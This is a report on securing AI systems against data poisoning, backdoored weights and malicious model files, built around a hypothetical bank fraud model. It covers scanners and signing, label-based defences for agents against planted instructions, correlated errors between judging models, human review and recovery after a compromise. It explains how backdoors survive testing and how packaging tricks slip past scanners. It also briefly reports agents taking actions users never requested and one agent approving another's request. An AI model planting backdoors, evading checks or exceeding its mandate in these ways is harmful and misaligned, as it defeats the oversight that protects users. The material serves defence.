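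Experts may also worry more about some attacks than recorded incidents justify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first for the third year running. OWASP also warns in its guidance that attackers can use poisoning to manipulate business decisions, according to SC Media, but this warning is not a count of actual cases.

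### How the two routes compare

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) compares conventional and AI-specific threats in a table, on properties such as the attacker's goal and the usual defences, but does not measure which are easier to carry out. On expertise, the table suggests that attacks on AI are harder because they require knowledge of machine learning as well as ordinary attack skills. That is true of some attacks, but posting a false web page requires neither. Of the paper's 93 threats, 55 came from research literature and only 38 from two incident databases.

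A direct test would give two teams identical copies of a bank's system, the same initial access and the same budget. One team would try to get a payment released through the data, and the other through conventional flaws. The experimenters would record how often each team succeeded, how long it took and whether the bank's staff noticed. Neither Foundjem and colleagues nor Smith and Ingram ran such a test. Cesarano and Monperrus measured the size of the supply chain instead.

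The claim is convincing about access. People with no rights in a system can sometimes influence its decisions through the data it collects, and Biba's model explains why permissions alone do not prevent this. The evidence does not show that escalation through AI is easier overall. Anyone who already holds a powerful credential can usually change a file or a payment rule more quickly and precisely than they could retrain a model. According to CyberDefenders, real attacks on AI usually begin with an ordinary intrusion, and 14 of ATLAS's 16 categories of attacker objective come from MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks.

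Whether escalation is easier therefore depends on the system. Poisoning is most attractive where an organisation accepts outside records, retrains its model often, acts on outputs automatically and lets the attacker submit the input that contains the trigger. The hypothetical bank's fraud model meets all four conditions. The same attack is much harder against a language model that its developer trains once a year and whose advice a specialist checks before acting on it. But if that model searches the web, an attacker may be able to influence its advice within a day by publishing a page.

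## Checking data and models before deployment

Before the bank deploys a new fraud model, it can check the training data, the software that trains the model and the finished model file. Many of these checks compare a file with an earlier record of it. They catch later changes but miss a file that was already compromised when the bank recorded it. Other checks look for malicious content directly, but they can miss attacks and raise false alarms.

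### The dataset

Suppose again that the label supplier delivers its records on 20 March and the bank trains on them on 1 April. On delivery, the bank can make a fixed copy of the data and store a hash of each file where the people who handle the data cannot change the hashes. The training job computes the hashes again and stops if any differ. This prevents the bank from training on labels that an intruder edited in its storage on 25 March. It does not detect false labels that came from the supplier, because the hashes were computed from the files the supplier sent.

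Cesarano and Monperrus mention two tools, DVC and lakeFS, that give each version of a dataset a permanent reference. Snapshots also expose changes that aren't meant as attacks, such as a data vendor altering its cleaning procedure without announcing a new version. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends a hash for every entry. This blocks the attack Carlini and colleagues described, which relies on buying expired domains.

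In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version, origin, hashes, size and any processing. It also recommends that developers protect the proportions in which they mix their sources. In its example, 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who raised the forum share to 20% would quadruple the influence of forum posts, but every document would still match its hash.

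Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, warn that an attacker can tamper with provenance records to disguise poisoned data. Very detailed records can also reveal how an organisation's infrastructure works.

A hash cannot verify that a label is true, so the bank has to check some labels against another source. Random checks work well for finding a careless supplier's errors but can easily miss the few labels that a careful attacker falsifies. If 100 of 100,000 labels are false, the bank must recheck about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a single false label would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

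### Filtering out poison

Some filters remove records that seem out of place. "Spectral signatures", a method Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, trains a model on the suspect data and examines the model's internal values for each record. Among records with the same label, it finds the direction in which those values vary most and removes the records furthest from the average in that direction. The method relies on poisoned records sharing something, such as a trigger, that separates them from the rest. An attacker who knows this can choose poison that resembles the clean records around it. In 2026, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* reported attacks that evade existing defences for models that predict numbers.

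Poisoned examples are harder to filter out of language-model data. Hu and colleagues planted their command using declarations that looked like forum answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard web filters passed poisoned and clean examples at similar rates.

Even an imperfect filter can raise the attacker's costs, however. If a filter removes a share d of the poison, an attacker who needs n documents in the training set has to get

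n ÷ (1 − d)

documents as far as the filter. With Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. A filter that caught 95% of the poison would leave about 12 of the 250, so the attacker would need 5,000. By the earlier estimate for web comments, that means posting about 126,000 comments instead of 6,300. Automated software could still do this, though site owners would be more likely to notice.

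The filter in this example also flags some clean documents by mistake. The 260 billion tokens that trained Souly and colleagues' largest model would fill about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones, so a 1% error rate on clean documents would produce about 1.5 million false alarms. A developer can discard that many documents, but nobody could read them all to find the poisoned ones. The bank can discard less of its data, because unusual payments are often the fraudulent ones its model needs to learn from.

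### Packages and builds

Package pinning restricts the installer to an exact version of each package, preferably with a matching hash. A bank that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious releases of March 2026. A hash would also have stopped the false torchtriton package, which had the right name but different contents. Pinning does not help if the package was already malicious when the bank chose it.

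The pins also have to cover the tools that build and test the software, since the LiteLLM attackers got in through an unpinned security scanner. Somebody must keep updating the pins for thousands of packages, or the bank will miss security fixes. Waiting a few days before accepting new releases would have kept out the bad LiteLLM releases, which PyPI quarantined after about 40 minutes. But the delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

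Model repositories also need to be pinned to a fixed revision, because an owner can replace the files after the bank has tested them. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Hugging Face's documentation recommends that when a model comes with its own code, users pin a revision and check the code before running it.

Isolating each training job limits what a malicious package can do. The bank can run each job in a fresh environment with no internet access and permission to read one snapshot and write one new checkpoint. OWASP similarly recommends separate areas for preparing data, training models and developing applications. A malicious package in an isolated job can't send stolen credentials to its author or alter the bank's stored data. It can still corrupt the new weights, because the job must be able to write them.

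### File formats that cannot run code

If the bank downloads a model instead of training one, just opening the file may be dangerous, because a Pickle file can contain instructions that the loading program executes. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed structure, which prevents the attack that Wiz used against Hugging Face's servers, provided that the loading program has no flaw of its own. These formats don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, and a repository may pair a safe weights file with a malicious wrapper.

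Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company can refuse such files. Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft's Azure cloud, for instance, requires Safetensors and a security scan before it imports a model.

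Another option is a restricted loader, which opens a Pickle file but permits only operations on an approved list. In its developers' tests, PickleBall, one such loader, blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones. Many harmless models use functions that an attacker could also use, so a list strict enough to be safe prevents some of them from loading.

### How well scanners find malicious files

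Scanners inspect a model file and warn the user about dangerous contents. Most read the file without running it and look for names of functions that could do harm. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested several scanners on the PickleBall collection. Their own tool, ModelShield, instead runs the model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. It raises an alarm if the requests match one of 195 attack patterns.

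Qin and colleagues built a larger test set with 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. Their tool, DITTO, simulates loading a Pickle file without running its risky operations. It then gives the security-relevant steps to a language model and asks whether they look like normal loading. Their percentages in this table cover only the files that each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Files processed, Qin and colleagues |
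|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 79.3% |
| PickleScan | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 0% | 28.7% | 98.3% |
| Fickling | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| ModelAudit | 2 of 84 | 91 of 252 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% | 100% |

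The two studies disagree completely about how many malicious files Fickling misses. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, so the two teams may have used different versions or settings, or counted failed scans differently. The choice of files cannot explain the disagreement, because all but nine of Qin and colleagues' malicious models came from the collection that Ali and Case used. Both studies found that Fickling flags nearly every harmless model, which makes it useless for deciding which models to accept.

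ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than they look. In 23 cases the file ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, and most of the others could not run properly in the test environment. Ali and Case do not count these as classification errors. However, a file that prints a message when opened can run code, and a cautious bank would want to know that.

DITTO's results depend on which language model makes the judgement. When Qin and colleagues replaced the usual one with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this, but they describe the test as preliminary.

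Attackers can also avoid detection by changing how they package a file. Of ten packaging tricks Ali and Case tried, ModelScan caught two, PickleScan and Fickling three each, and ModelAudit five. ModelShield caught all ten, because the packaging does not change what the code does when it runs. In March 2026, an attacker used one of these tricks in a Hugging Face repository that supposedly held a language model with about 300 MB of weights. Its main file was only 10.2 kB and opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the victim's machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it, though a simple check of the file's size would have raised suspicion.

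#### False alarms when malicious files are rare

Test collections contain a far higher proportion of malicious files than users normally encounter. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 recent Hugging Face models and confirmed 41 as malicious, about one in 2,600. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would flag roughly 735 harmless models in that set, so even if it caught all 41 malicious ones, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

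Real scanners did worse. Ali and Case ran all the conventional ones on a sample of 10,000 models. The scanners together flagged 565 models, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield missed three of those eight, so the larger scan probably included more malicious models than the 41 identified.

Hugging Face's own labels also include false alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 popular Pickle models that the site had labelled "unsafe" and found every one harmless. The site had marked another 2,998 with "caution", about a third of those it had scanned. People who see this many warnings will learn to ignore them.

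*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled malicious test files "Safe" when they used Skops, a format that none of its scanners supported. The bank should therefore reject any file that its scanner cannot read. Ali and Case recommend using both a scanner that only reads files, which can find dormant code, and one that runs them, which can detect disguised code. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is fast enough for a bank that adopts a few models a year.

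### Signing the finished model

Once the bank trusts a checkpoint, it can sign it so that the deployment software rejects anything else. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing specification sets out a common method. The signer's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The user's software then recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), signers can use an ordinary key, a chain of certificates or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to keep a long-lived key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore confirms a signer's identity through an existing login system and records the signature in a public log. Someone whose identity was stolen could find unexpected signatures there.

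A signature exposes any change made to files after they are signed, including a swapped checkpoint. It does not stop an attacker who has stolen signing credentials, or detect that the supplier poisoned the weights before the bank signed them. The signature must also cover the wrapper code and settings, but Arif and colleagues report that publishers on open model sites rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and configuration files as code that users may edit.

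Engineers who convert a model to lower precision after signing it must sign it again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that re-signing is slow for models of a terabyte or more. It proposes a Merkle tree, which hashes a file in blocks and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. If an engineer changes one block out of 1,024, the software recomputes only that block's hash and ten combined ones. The tree saves little work after a conversion to lower precision, because nearly every block changes.

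Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue with the OpenSSF method, but many published models have no signature, as Batzolis and colleagues note. Signatures also give no protection unless they are checked, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to arrange the check themselves when their servers download a model. OWASP's page still describes a signing standard as future work, although the OpenSSF specification now provides one.

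Researchers are also working on proof-of-training methods, which let a developer verify that a model came from a specified training process, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). This would go further than a signature, which only identifies who approved the file, but it would not establish that the training data were trustworthy. Other techniques are meant to recognise a model by patterns in its weights or behaviour, but how well they withstand later changes to the model is still an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

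### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. A bank can use the list to find out quickly whether it uses a dataset or package that has turned out to be malicious, although the list doesn't stop attacks by itself. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, is now the international standard ECMA-424.

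The information needed to fill in an AI bill of materials is often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The basic required fields were complete, but fields specific to AI, such as a model's limitations and responsible use, were often weak or empty. The researchers generated the files themselves, so their results show how much information publishers make available, not how many publishers supply a bill of materials.

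A complete list can also be false. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can forge these records, and a supplier who sells false labels is unlikely to declare them. A signature would identify who vouched for the list, which helps with accountability but doesn't make the list true.

### Why good test scores do not rule out a backdoor

The bank's last check before release is usually a test on payments whose correct labels it knows. A backdoor passes if none of those payments contains the trigger, which is very likely. Suppose the trigger is one particular six-character payment reference made of letters and digits. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, such references. If the bank tests the model on 100,000 payments with random references, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is

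100,000 ÷ 2,176,782,336 ≈ 0.005%

Even if one did, a single extra error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. A larger test helps very little. Testing groups of similar payments works better when the trigger occurs naturally, such as a company's name, but the bank has to guess which groups to test.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger limit in 2022. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by submitting inputs and examining the outputs. The proof does not show that real attackers use such backdoors. It also assumes the attacker controls the training, so it does not directly apply to the label supplier.

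A developer with access to the weights can inspect the model directly. Early methods searched for a small change that would push every input towards the same class. They suit images better than text, where a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, allows about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), researchers at Microsoft narrowed the search for backdoor triggers by using the fact that language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests whether any of them cause the unusual internal patterns that the researchers had seen with known triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13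 clean models.

That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The method also works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. The test models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the scanner would find one from pre-training, like Hu and colleagues'. An attacker who knew about the scanner might also train the model not to reproduce the poisoned text.

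The bank also has to test the exact file it will release, because converting a model to lower precision can activate hidden behaviour. These tests may still miss some attacks, since Batzolis and colleagues cite models that attackers design to appear safe during testing.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Certified defences mathematically limit how much harm a given amount of poisoned data can do, whether or not anybody detects it. *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, splits the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on each new case, and the majority decides.

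Suppose the bank splits its data into 50 parts, and the 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 to hold a payment. One altered record can affect only the part that contains it, and so can change only one vote. In the worst case, each altered record moves a vote from "hold" to "release". After r such changes, the vote is

35 − r for "hold", 15 + r for "release"

With nine altered records, the vote is still 26 to 24 for holding the payment. With ten it is 25 to 25, and the decision stays the same only if the bank holds payments on a tie. Without knowing whether its data contain poison, the bank can conclude that honest data would have produced the same decision, provided no more than nine records differ from what an honest supplier would have sent.

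This count assumes that the supplier cannot move a record to another part, for example because the bank assigns records by a payment number that it controls. Levine and Feizi's method instead assigns each record by a hash of its contents, so editing a record may move it to another part and affect two classifiers. The same vote would then tolerate only four or five edits. Adding or deleting a record still affects only one part.

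On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that are harder to classify, they could do so against only nine. Later variants such as Finite Aggregation (2022) improved the guarantees by letting classifiers share data in a controlled way, but they still rely on many separately trained models.

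The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from a small share of the data. The bank must also run all of them on every payment. Tolerating 100 altered labels requires a lead of more than 200 votes, and therefore at least 201 classifiers even if they all agree. The hypothetical bank receives about 730,000 fraudulent payments a year, so each classifier would see about 3,600 of them. That may be enough for a simple model, but the classifiers will disagree most about borderline payments, which are the ones an attacker can most easily push across the threshold.

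The drawback is much greater for a large language model. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models. If developers divided the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model among 501 models, each would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

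Voting also works poorly for text. Two correct answers may have few words in common, so there may be no majority, and a vote on each successive word would require running every model at every step. Fine-tuning 501 copies of one pre-trained model on separate data would take less compute, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. Any backdoor from pre-training would be in all 501 copies and could control every vote.

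### What the guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks, the known defences and their limits. It is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. The Coalition for Secure AI gives more specific instructions. Besides the data manifest, it recommends that developers pin every package with a verified hash, sign checkpoints, and verify them before each further stage of training. It also warns that standard quality checks may miss advanced poisoning.

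Government guidance concentrates on data. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organisations track where data came from, use hashes to detect changes, sign trusted revisions and process data on trusted infrastructure. They identify three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified ("poisoned") data, and data drift, where the data a system receives gradually diverge from its training data. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 covers the whole life of an AI system in 13 principles, but Batzolis and colleagues criticise it for staying at the level of general policy.

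Batzolis and colleagues also compared NIST's separate risk management framework, the EU's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. They found that requirements for documents, logs and reports apply mostly to how a model is distributed and used, while the choices that shape it most, such as which data to train on, come earlier and receive less outside scrutiny. They based this finding on their own sorting of the provisions and did not measure how organisations comply. The bank's situation is consistent with the finding, since an auditor who saw only the signed model and its test results would have no reason to question the supplier's labels.

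## Limiting the damage of a compromised model and recovering from it

Suppose the bank's new fraud model contains a backdoor and has passed every check before release. The attacker sends 20 payments a day with the trigger, and the model gives all of them low scores. If each payment costs the bank €5,000 and it recovers none of the money, the loss after T days is

20 × €5,000 × T = €100,000 × T

The bank loses €700,000 if it detects the backdoor after 7 days and €3 million if it detects it after 30. A clean model would also have missed about two of the 20 payments, so the backdoor accounts for about nine-tenths of these losses. The bank can reduce the loss by detecting the backdoor sooner or by limiting what the model's output can cause each day. It can set these limits in advance, without knowing what the backdoor does.

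### Limits on what an output can cause

The program that runs the fraud model needs to read a payment and return a score, but not to change the threshold τ, open the customer database or submit payments. Without those extra permissions, malicious code hidden in a model file could corrupt the scores but could not send money itself. Narrow permissions do little against the backdoor, however, because the bank has authorised its screening software to release payments with low scores.

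A fixed rule outside the model can stop some of those payments. Let R(x) = 1 for any payment over €3,000 to a payee the customer has never paid before. The decision rule π becomes

hold if y > τ or R(x) = 1, otherwise release

The backdoor lowers the score y but has no effect on R. If the attacker's payments all go to new payees, the bank holds every one. The rule must depend on facts that the attacker cannot easily change, such as the amount and the customer's payment history. It will also hold honest payments, such as a customer's first payment to a builder. An attacker who knows the rule can send €2,900 at a time, which reduces the daily take to €58,000 for 20 payments.

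Suppose the bank automatically releases a total of no more than €10,000 a day to any one payee and holds the rest for an analyst. With this daily limit, an attacker with m accounts to receive the money can take at most m × €10,000 a day.

| Limit per payee | Accounts the attacker controls | Daily loss | Loss after 7 days | Loss after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | €100,000 | €700,000 | €3 million |
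| €10,000 | 1 | €10,000 | €70,000 | €300,000 |
| €10,000 | 4 | €40,000 | €280,000 | €1.2 million |
| €10,000 | 10 | €100,000 | €700,000 | €3 million |

The limit is therefore worth as much as the trouble of opening another account.

A limit can also delay detection. At 20 payments a day, the fall in the bank's overall detection rate would stand out after five days at the earliest, when the attacker would have taken €500,000. An attacker who kept to two payments a day would stay under the limit, and the fall would take about 500 days to stand out, by which time the loss would be about €5 million. Victims' complaints would probably expose the attack much sooner, but only if somebody checks whether several complaints name the same payee. The bank should pair the limit with an alarm for payees who repeatedly come close to it.

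If two people with separate accounts must approve any change to τ or a payment limit, a thief with one manager's credential cannot make the change alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person who reviews an AI system's output should not benefit from approving it. At the bank, this would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on the number of payments processed. Approval must also come through an account that no agent can use. Otherwise, one agent could approve another's request, as happened in Google's repository.

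### Labels on untrusted data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts the actions that data with a given label may influence. It applies Biba's idea of integrity levels inside an agent. Suppose the bank turns its assistant into an agent that can release held payments. The control would work as follows:

1. Software labels the analyst's request "trusted" and a page from Marlow Trading's website "untrusted".
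2. Anything the model produces after reading both is untrusted, because a result is only as trustworthy as its worst source.
3. Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the label with a rule for that tool. Any data may influence a document search, but only trusted data may influence the release of a payment.
4. If the call breaks the rule, the software blocks it or asks a person.

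The model can propose any call it likes, but as *APPA* (2026) puts it in describing one such design, it "cannot manufacture authorization".

Reading one untrusted page can make everything an agent does afterwards untrusted. Some systems therefore store untrusted text in a variable hidden from the model that chooses the agent's actions. A separate model without tools can read the variable and extract details such as a date.

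#### One evaluation, and a less favourable one

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a Microsoft-led study, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an agent of this kind, Prudentia, which takes each tool's rules into account when planning. They first used WASP, a benchmark in which a browsing agent must post a comment or upvote a post while attackers plant instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Across four OpenAI models, the attacks diverted a plain agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent. With o3-mini on Reddit, for example, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3% because the planted instructions no longer interfered with the model's work.

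Kolluri and colleagues then used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, to count how many tasks an agent could finish without asking for human approval. The plain agent in this comparison had to ask before every consequential action.

| Agent, using o3-mini | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with labels | 35.5% |
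| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text in variables | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | 59.1% |

The zero on WASP follows from the design. An agent can upvote a post without reading the hostile text in it, so the software can keep that text away from the planning model entirely. But many useful tasks require the agent to use information from outside. To pay an invoice, for example, it has to use the account number on the invoice.

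In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) show how much labels can interfere with such tasks. Their agent writes a complete plan before it reads any outside data, so a hostile document cannot add a step. But a correct plan to pay an invoice can still send the money to a false account number, which the labels are meant to prevent. In 949 attacks on AgentDojo, labels reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero, a difference of four attacks, all in banking tasks. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the software refused to use outside data in sensitive actions.

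Endorsement can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as a controlled exception that lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose. The bank could endorse an account number after comparing it with the supplier's contract. Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a whole document, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. But one careless endorsement then lets an attacker's email direct all ten actions.

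Another approach is to remove labels that data picked up needlessly. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. A rule based on those labels blocked all 34 attack calls. This is encouraging, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a true success rate of up to about 8% for such attacks. Relying on an estimate also gives a weaker guarantee than keeping every label.

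#### Why labels miss a backdoor in the weights

In the earlier notation, the software computes the label of an output y from the labels of the input x and the retrieved context c, without considering the weights θ. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planning model is trustworthy, and Girrens and Wang exclude failures that arise inside the model.

Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger, a company's name in a file path, could therefore arrive in an employee's normal request. The software would treat the request as trusted, and so also the malicious command the model produced from it. A rule that checked only for untrusted data would let the command through. If the trigger instead arrived in a web page, the rule could block the command, but this would not reveal that the model had a backdoor.

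If the bank labeled the weights themselves according to their training data, a model trained on public web text would be untrusted, along with everything it produced, and the agent could take no sensitive action. Labels are also of little use for the fraud model, which must make decisions about payments from people the bank does not trust.

### Checking one model with another

The bank might release a payment only if two models both give it a low score. If each model misses a share p of frauds, the share that both miss is

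p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p = 10% and independent errors (ρ = 0), both miss 1% of frauds, or 20 of the 2,000 that the bank receives each day. If ρ is 0.21, they both miss 2.9%, or about 58.

The value 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language models judging other models' answers. Fraud models may have a higher or lower correlation. At 0.21, a second model would still help, but it would let through nearly three times as many frauds as the bank would expect from independent checks.

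Models may make the same mistakes because they share origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. Using a second model from another provider may not solve this, since in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and could not determine whether shared training or ambiguous instructions were responsible. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

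These measurements concern ordinary mistakes. A shared backdoor would be worse, because both models would fail on the payments the attacker chose, even if they rarely erred on the same payments otherwise. Two teams that fine-tune the same parent checkpoint could inherit the same backdoor, because clean post-training does not always remove it.

Shared data can have the same effect. In the eight-payment example, the supplier's two false labels moved the boundary from 6 to 7.5. A second model trained in the same way on the same labels would also put the boundary at 7.5 and release the payment of 7, whereas one trained on correct labels from the bank's own analysts would put it at 6 and hold the payment. The bank therefore needs to ask where a second model's data and starting weights came from, which matters more than who sells it.

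### Checking the model with people

The bank's analysts review only held payments, so they never see the ones that the backdoor releases. To catch those, the bank also has to check some released payments. If it releases a million payments a day and analysts check 1,000 at random, they will come across one of the attacker's 20 daily payments about once every 50 days. A targeted sample works much better. If all 20 go to recently opened accounts, and the bank sends 10,000 payments a day to such accounts, 1,000 random checks among those would include an average of two of the attacker's payments a day.

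The reviewer must then recognise the fraud. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject each action approved about 40% of the unrequested ones. The prompts described each action without recommending approval, so an assistant that argued for release might persuade reviewers more often.

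Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance that allowed an action, forbade it or required asking them each time. About 60% of the unrequested actions went through, mostly because participants approved them when asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to the same people at the same moment as before. Trained analysts with real money at stake may be more careful than Yan's participants, but they also see far more than 18 cases.

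*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who face many requests come to approve them by reflex, and how trust in the system stops them from forming their own view of the case. Users may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned approval prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These figures don't measure how often review fails, because people don't report the cases where it works.

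*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US government that approval fatigue was a core weakness, and that Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. That would reduce the number of cases people review, but a backdoored model may show no uncertainty about a harmful action and may understate its impact. At the bank, fixed rules on amounts and payees should therefore determine which cases go to a person.

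Reviewers also need evidence that did not pass through the suspect model. If the compromised assistant writes the summary an analyst relies on, the analyst is checking the attacker's version of the payment. A screen that shows the original records and their sources gives the analyst a better chance of catching fraud. The bank can measure how well this works by inserting known frauds among the cases and counting how many the analysts approve.

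### Recovering from a compromise

Suppose the bank finds on 1 May that the backdoor came from the label supplier's 20 March delivery. The compromised model has been in use since 1 April, so the attacker has had 30 days to exploit it. Batzolis and colleagues warn that controls around a deployed model can rarely repair a compromise introduced during development. The bank will have to replace the model, but first it has to stop the losses.

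The first step is to stop the model's automated actions. Holding all of the bank's million daily payments would block the attacker but also halt normal business, so the bank needs a fallback it has already tested. For example, fixed rules could release small payments to familiar payees and hold the rest. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training module hosted by the EU, suggests reverting to a safe fallback model when a system behaves abnormally. The bank should also pause retraining and automatic updates, and save a copy of the compromised model and its logs before anyone changes them.

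Next, the bank must revoke credentials before it restores anything, or an attacker who still has a working key could overwrite the clean model with another bad one. It closes the supplier's access to the data store and replaces every key that the training job or the affected machines could read. Changing a password may not be enough, because access tokens issued earlier can remain valid.

The bank then traces the altered data forwards to find the affected versions. The March delivery went into the April model and any test model, compressed copy or other product built from the same data. The bank also has to check earlier deliveries, since the supplier may have altered those too. The date of the first known fraud shows only when the attacker began to use the backdoor. AI systems often lack the links between datasets and models that this search requires.

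After that, the bank restores a trusted model and its data. The March model is the obvious candidate because the bank trained it before the bad delivery. The bank should verify the model's signature and run it on the attacker's known payments to see whether it holds them. The bank also has to return the settings, software packages and retrieval index to versions that work together. The older model may miss newer kinds of fraud, so the bank may need to keep the stricter rules in place for a while.

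Because the supplier's labels were false, the bank must also retrain the model, either from scratch or from a checkpoint that predates those labels. It must first correct the labels on the attacker's 600 released payments. If the backdoor came from a downloaded parent model, retraining on the bank's clean records may not remove it, and the bank should start from a different parent.

Finally, the bank reviews past decisions. It can run the restored model on all 30 million payments from April and list those that the compromised model released but the restored one would have held. If the list contains 0.1% of the payments, analysts have 30,000 to examine. The attacker's 600 should be among them, except for any that the restored model would also have released. The bank can then try to recover the money, warn customers and correct its records. It should also look for honest payments that the compromised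 model held by mistake. An agent needs a wider review, because if it ran an attacker's program, other software may remain on the machine, and the bank would have to rebuild it.

Each step depends on records that the bank made before the attack.

| Step | Records that must already exist | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automated action | A list of every system that acts on the model's output | A forgotten system continues to act on it |
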